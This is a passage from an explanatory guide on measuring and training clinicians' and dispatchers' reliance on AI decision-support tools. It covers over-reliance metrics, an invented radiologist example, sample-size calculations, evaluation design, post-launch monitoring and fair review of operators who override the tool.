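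These shares can blame the tool for the operator's own mistakes. If a radiologist and the software both miss a fracture, her final "normal" counts as following a wrong output, although she would have written the same thing without the software. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, explain that nobody can infer reliance from a case where the first judgement and the advice agree. Two further shares therefore count only the disagreements:

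Right judgements given up = right first judgements that the operator dropped for the tool's wrong output ÷ all cases where the operator was right at first and the tool was wrong

Corrections refused = wrong first judgements that the operator kept despite a right output ÷ all cases where the operator was wrong at first and the tool was right

Many researchers report the opposite shares: "relative self-reliance", the share of right judgements that people kept, and "relative AI reliance", the share of corrections they accepted. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found little agreement on which measures to use. Ten studies counted all outputs, ten counted disagreements, and two used a scheme based on whether the tool's influence helped or harmed.

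Studies can also use the same name for different calculations. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses "over-reliance" to mean the share of right judgements given up, as defined above. Raees and Papangelis print a formula for over-reliance that divides by all disagreements, including those where the tool was right. A report on training should therefore give the counts as well as the percentages.

### Two operators with the same accuracy

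In an invented example, two radiologists, Clara and Daniel, each judge 40 X-rays before and after seeing the output of fracture-detection software, which is wrong on 10 of them. Neither changes an answer that matches the software's output.

| | Clara | Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| First judgements right | 28 of 40 (70%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |
| Final decisions right | 31 of 40 (78%) | 31 of 40 (78%) |
| Agreement with the software | 37 of 40 (93%) | 27 of 40 (68%) |
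| Wrong outputs followed | 8 of 10 (80%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Right outputs rejected | 1 of 30 (3%) | 6 of 30 (20%) |
| Right judgements given up | 6 of 8 (75%) | 1 of 8 (13%) |
| Corrections refused | 1 of 10 (10%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |

Clara and Daniel need different training, but their accuracy doesn't show this, because they read equally well alone and gain equally from the software. In the eight cases that Clara had judged correctly and the software had not, she switched to the software's answer six times, so she needs practice with its errors. Daniel rejected six of the ten corrections that would have helped him, so he needs to practise going back to the image when the software disagrees with him. Telling them both to be more sceptical of the software would help Clara but make Daniel worse.

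An assessor who counts every case can easily overlook Daniel's problem. He rejected only 20% of the correct outputs, but 20 of the 30 correct outputs matched what he already thought, so he had no reason to reject them.

The test also makes the two radiologists look more alike than they would be at work. If the software is wrong in 10% of ordinary cases instead of 25%, and they respond in the same way, Clara would be right 89% of the time and Daniel 79%. Daniel loses more because the software's outputs are right more often in ordinary cases. Clara would still score slightly below the software alone, which would be right 90% of the time.

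An assessor with enough cases should calculate the shares separately for cases the tool flagged and cases it didn't. In Berlin, practice with the tool's misses improved students' checking only when the tool raised no flag. A combined figure could hide the lack of improvement on flagged cases.

### What a ratio can hide

In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) applied measures like these to ear infections. In Sweden, 259 primary care doctors and medical students classified 21 photographs of eardrums as showing a normal ear, fluid behind the eardrum or an acute infection. They then saw the same photographs in a new order, with suggestions that the researchers had written and presented as AI output. The suggestions were right for 18 photographs and wrong for three. Accuracy rose from 64% to 75%.

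The researchers reported ratios instead of shares. Participants who had been right at first and then saw a wrong suggestion ended up wrong 174 times and right 148 times. The researchers call the ratio of these two counts, 1.2, automation bias, and treat a value above 1 as a sign that the AI misled people. A similar ratio, "detrimental algorithmic aversion", compares the corrections people refused with those they accepted. Dividing either ratio by one plus itself converts it to a share.

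| Clinical experience | Automation bias ratio | As a share | Aversion ratio | As a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 1.4 | 58% | 1.1 | 52% |
| Up to 5 years | 1.2 | 55% | 1.0 | 50% |
| 6 to 10 years | 1.1 | 52% | 0.75 | 43% |
| 11 years or more | 0.9 | 47% | 0.68 | 40% |

Incorrect suggestions misled even the most experienced doctors, who lost 47% of their right answers when the suggestion was wrong. On the three photographs with wrong suggestions, their accuracy fell from 56% to 36%. Hedman and colleagues write that these doctors, whose ratio is below 1, were not misled. But a ratio of 1 means that people gave way half the time, which makes it a strange threshold between safe and unsafe.

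The wrong suggestions may not have caused all of these changes. When the first answer and the suggestion were both right, participants still ended up wrong in 284 of 3,132 cases (9%), presumably because they had only 30 seconds per photograph and judged some inconsistently. The photographs with wrong suggestions were also harder, so participants were probably less consistent on them. A group that judged the photographs twice without suggestions would have shown how often answers change anyway.

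Dermatologists in another study had almost the opposite problem. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to judge whether skin lesions were malignant, first alone and then with AI advice. The dermatologists gave up 82 of 569 right judgements (14%), but kept their wrong judgement in 1,245 of the 1,384 cases where the AI corrected them (90%). Their accuracy rose by only one percentage point. A course on automation bias would have addressed the 82 judgements they gave up, but might have led them to reject even more corrections.

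### How small numbers mislead

Clara's 75% is based on eight decisions. If she gave up four of eight right judgements on a similar test after training, the share would fall to 50%, but chance could easily produce a change that size. Likewise, someone who follows 40% of wrong outputs on average will follow two or fewer out of ten about one time in six, even if they have learned nothing.

Large studies have the same difficulty, because only a small share of their cases is informative. The 46 physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study made 736 decisions, but the physician was right at first and the chatbot wrong in only 48 of them. The physicians kept their answer in 65% of the 48, with a plausible range from 51% to 78%. They gave way in 15 of 23 cases where they thought a cited source supported the wrong answer, and in 2 of 25 where they did not. This suggests that trainers could usefully teach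 people to check such sources more carefully, but both groups are very small.

Suppose a service hopes that training will cut the share of wrong outputs followed from 40% to 20%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall that large, with the usual 5% risk of a false positive. The number of wrong-output decisions needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

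where p₁ is 0.40 and p₂ is 0.20. This gives 7.84 × 0.40 ÷ 0.04, or about 80 decisions in the trained group and 80 in the comparison group.

The formula assumes that the decisions are independent. Eight decisions by one radiologist tell the service less than eight decisions by eight radiologists, because a person who follows one wrong output is more likely to follow the next. To allow for this, multiply the 80 by

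1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of decisions from each operator and r is the correlation between decisions by the same person. If each operator contributes eight decisions and r is 0.2 (an assumption that a pilot could check), the multiplier is 2.4. The service then needs 192 decisions, or 24 operators in each group. Ignoring the correlation would have suggested ten.

More participants cannot make up for too few cases. Hedman and colleagues collected 777 decisions about wrong suggestions, but all concerned the same three photographs, so one unusually confusing eardrum could have changed the result a good deal.

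A department with eight radiologists can't reach these numbers. It could join other hospitals in an evaluation, or use its test to choose what to discuss with each radiologist, without claiming that the test proves the course worked.

### A fair evaluation

Staff often improve through practice alone. In Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), *AI, Take the Wheel*, quiz teams with AI teammates cut their wrong answers from 28% to 18% over successive rounds, without a course. An evaluation therefore needs a comparison group, which the AI-literacy trial in Pakistan lacked because everyone took the course. A hospital group with 48 radiologists could proceed as follows:

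1. All 48 take a baseline test of 40 cases, recording a judgement before and after they see the software's output.
2. The organisers draw lots. Half of the radiologists take the course now, and the other half take it after the evaluation ends.
3. A week after the course, everyone judges 40 new cases. Some of the software's errors are of kinds that the course taught and some are not.
4. Three months later, everyone judges another 40 new cases.
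5. The hospitals compare the two groups' ordinary work until the second group takes the course.

If the hospitals already run a general AI course, the comparison group could take that instead. The evaluation would then show whether the new course is better than the general one, but not whether either is better than no training. The retest shows whether the gains fade, as they did after the courses on probability. New cases that include both errors the course covered and errors it didn't show whether people have learned to search properly.

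At work the software is wrong in about 10% of cases, so a realistic test of 40 images would contain only four errors. The 40-case tests can include ten errors instead, as long as both groups see the same mix and nobody treats the scores as estimates of performance at work. To see how people behave when errors are rare, the hospitals can add 100 archived images over several weeks, with errors at the usual rate.

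Readers should see the software's output on those 100 images from the start, as they would on an ordinary day. Fogliato's experiment suggested that recording a first judgement makes people a little less likely to follow the software, so a test that always asks for one may overstate how well they do in ordinary work. Without first judgements, the assessor can't count disagreements. But the hospitals can hide the output from a random half of the readers for each image and compare how often the two halves find the fractures the software missed.

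#### Deciding in advance what counts as success

A course can reduce one kind of error while increasing another. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led people to accept more of the AI's corrections but also to give up more of their own right judgements. The organisers should therefore set two conditions before the course begins, for example that the share of right judgements given up must fall by at least a quarter and the share of corrections refused must not rise by more than five percentage points. Testing the second condition may require more operators than testing the first.

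Staff who follow fewer wrong outputs but reject more right ones may simply have become more sceptical. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes between losses from following a tool too often or too rarely and losses from telling cases apart badly, much as signal detection theory does. A good course should reduce the second kind of loss.

#### Effects that change with use

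Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of decision tools addressed how people's behaviour changes as they use a tool. They separate the effects of first using a tool, getting used to it, and losing it after long use. If a tool helped on the first day but did harm by the sixth month, a single average would hide the change.

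Their design randomly assigns some people to have the tool throughout and others never to have it, while the rest start or stop at different times. They show that trials that switch the tool on and off case by case, as the Copenhagen trial did, can give biased answers if each case affects how people handle the next. The design is for testing tools, but a large service could stagger training in a similar way, by training one site each month in random order and comparing trained sites with those still waiting.

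#### Outcomes in real work

Test results matter only if they carry over to patients. For radiologists, the hospitals can count fractures that the first report missed and a later scan revealed. An ambulance service can count the confirmed cardiac arrests that dispatchers recognised without a flag, and measure the time from each correct flag to the first chest compression. Such events may be too rare to show a difference between 24 trained and 24 untrained people, so the evaluators should also look at whether radiologists check by opening earlier scans and dispatchers by asking about breathing again. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), writing about chatbots in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that people who rely heavily on a system and seldom verify its output may be over-relying even when the usual measures look fine.

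The service has to choose these outcomes before the launch, or it may end up with none to report, like Seattle's fire department.

### Monitoring after launch

Monitoring has to include cases the tool didn't flag, because misses, unlike overrides, usually leave no record. If a department's fracture software misses a fracture in one of every 37 images it doesn't flag, a second radiologist could read 200 unflagged images each quarter without seeing the first report. About five would contain a fracture the software missed, and the department could see how many of those the first reader had caught.

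To check for missed cardiac arrests, an ambulance service should start from the confirmed arrests in hospital or ambulance records and listen to those calls that had no flag. Random sampling would not work. In Copenhagen, about 1 in 1,000 unflagged calls was an arrest, so a sample of 200 would probably contain none.

Reviewers should also examine a random sample of flagged cases, whether the operator accepted the flag or overrode it.

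The service should then break the results down by site and by patient or caller group. Suppose staff followed 12 of 60 wrong outputs overall, or 20%. That could mean 4 of 40 at the main hospital and 8 of 20 at a smaller one, where the night radiologist works alone. Extra training at the smaller hospital might be the wrong response if staff there follow wrong outputs because they have no time to check them.

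Breaking down the results by patient group also helps separate the tool's errors from staff errors. In the experiment by von Felten and colleagues, people used software to distinguish between colds, influenza and dengue fever. When the software's training data contained too many dengue cases, people found it harder to judge when to rely on it. If staff start making more mistakes with one group of patients, the service should first check whether the tool has become less accurate for that group.

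#### When to retrain

| What has changed | What to do first | When staff need training |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier updates the software | Run the new version on recent cases without showing staff its output, and compare its errors with the old ones | If it makes different kinds of error |
| Someone changes the threshold | Recalculate how many flags are right and how many cases the tool misses | Always, though a short briefing with the new counts may be enough |
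| The service takes on new patients or types of call | Measure the tool's errors in that group | If staff need to rely on it more or less than before |
| The display or the call script changes | Watch several shifts | If staff have stopped making the agreed check |
| Staff follow more wrong outputs | Check the workload and the difficulty of the cases | If they also do badly in a quiet test |
| Staff reject more right outputs | Check recent false alarms and the timing of flags | If the flags are as reliable and prompt as before |

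Wang and Baiocchi use the term "silent deployment" for a hidden run in which the tool processes real cases and records what it would have recommended. A hidden run is impossible if the supplier gives no notice of updates.

Managers need a numerical trigger for action, or they will react to every bad result. Suppose a department's staff judge 20 practice cases with seeded errors each quarter and usually follow the tool's wrong output in three of them (15%). If the decisions are independent and nothing has changed, staff will follow seven or more wrong outputs in only about 2% of quarters, so seven would be a reasonable trigger. A trigger of five would cause a false alarm in about one in six quarters. The errors must be seeded in practice cases because a wrong output on a live patient's scan would put that patient at risk.

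### Protecting staff who override the tool

Suppose a dispatcher gets a cardiac arrest flag from the tool and asks the caller to count breaths. The caller describes regular breathing, so the dispatcher rejects the flag, but the patient turns out to have been in arrest. A manager who knows the outcome may think she should have trusted the tool. If he disciplines her, her colleagues will learn to accept every flag, including the false ones.

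The service should write its rules for reviewing operators' decisions before launch, when nobody is arguing about a particular death. An override is reasonable if the operator made the agreed check and acted sensibly on the answer, whatever happened afterwards. Reviewers should judge the decision by what the operator knew at the time, and learn the outcome only after recording their view. They should ask the same questions of an operator who accepted a false alarm, because otherwise accepting the tool's alerts will be safer for the operator's career than overriding them.

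Individual test results should go to the operator and the trainer, while managers see only team totals. This makes it easier for people to admit that they copied the software, and stops managers from ranking staff on eight decisions each. A union or staff representative could help decide who may open the logs.

Even if operators are protected when they disagree with the tool, a supervisor should step in when an operator has had the training, time and authority to check flags but repeatedly closes them without looking. The supervisor should act on the missing checks, which the log can show, rather than on how often the operator disagreed with the tool.
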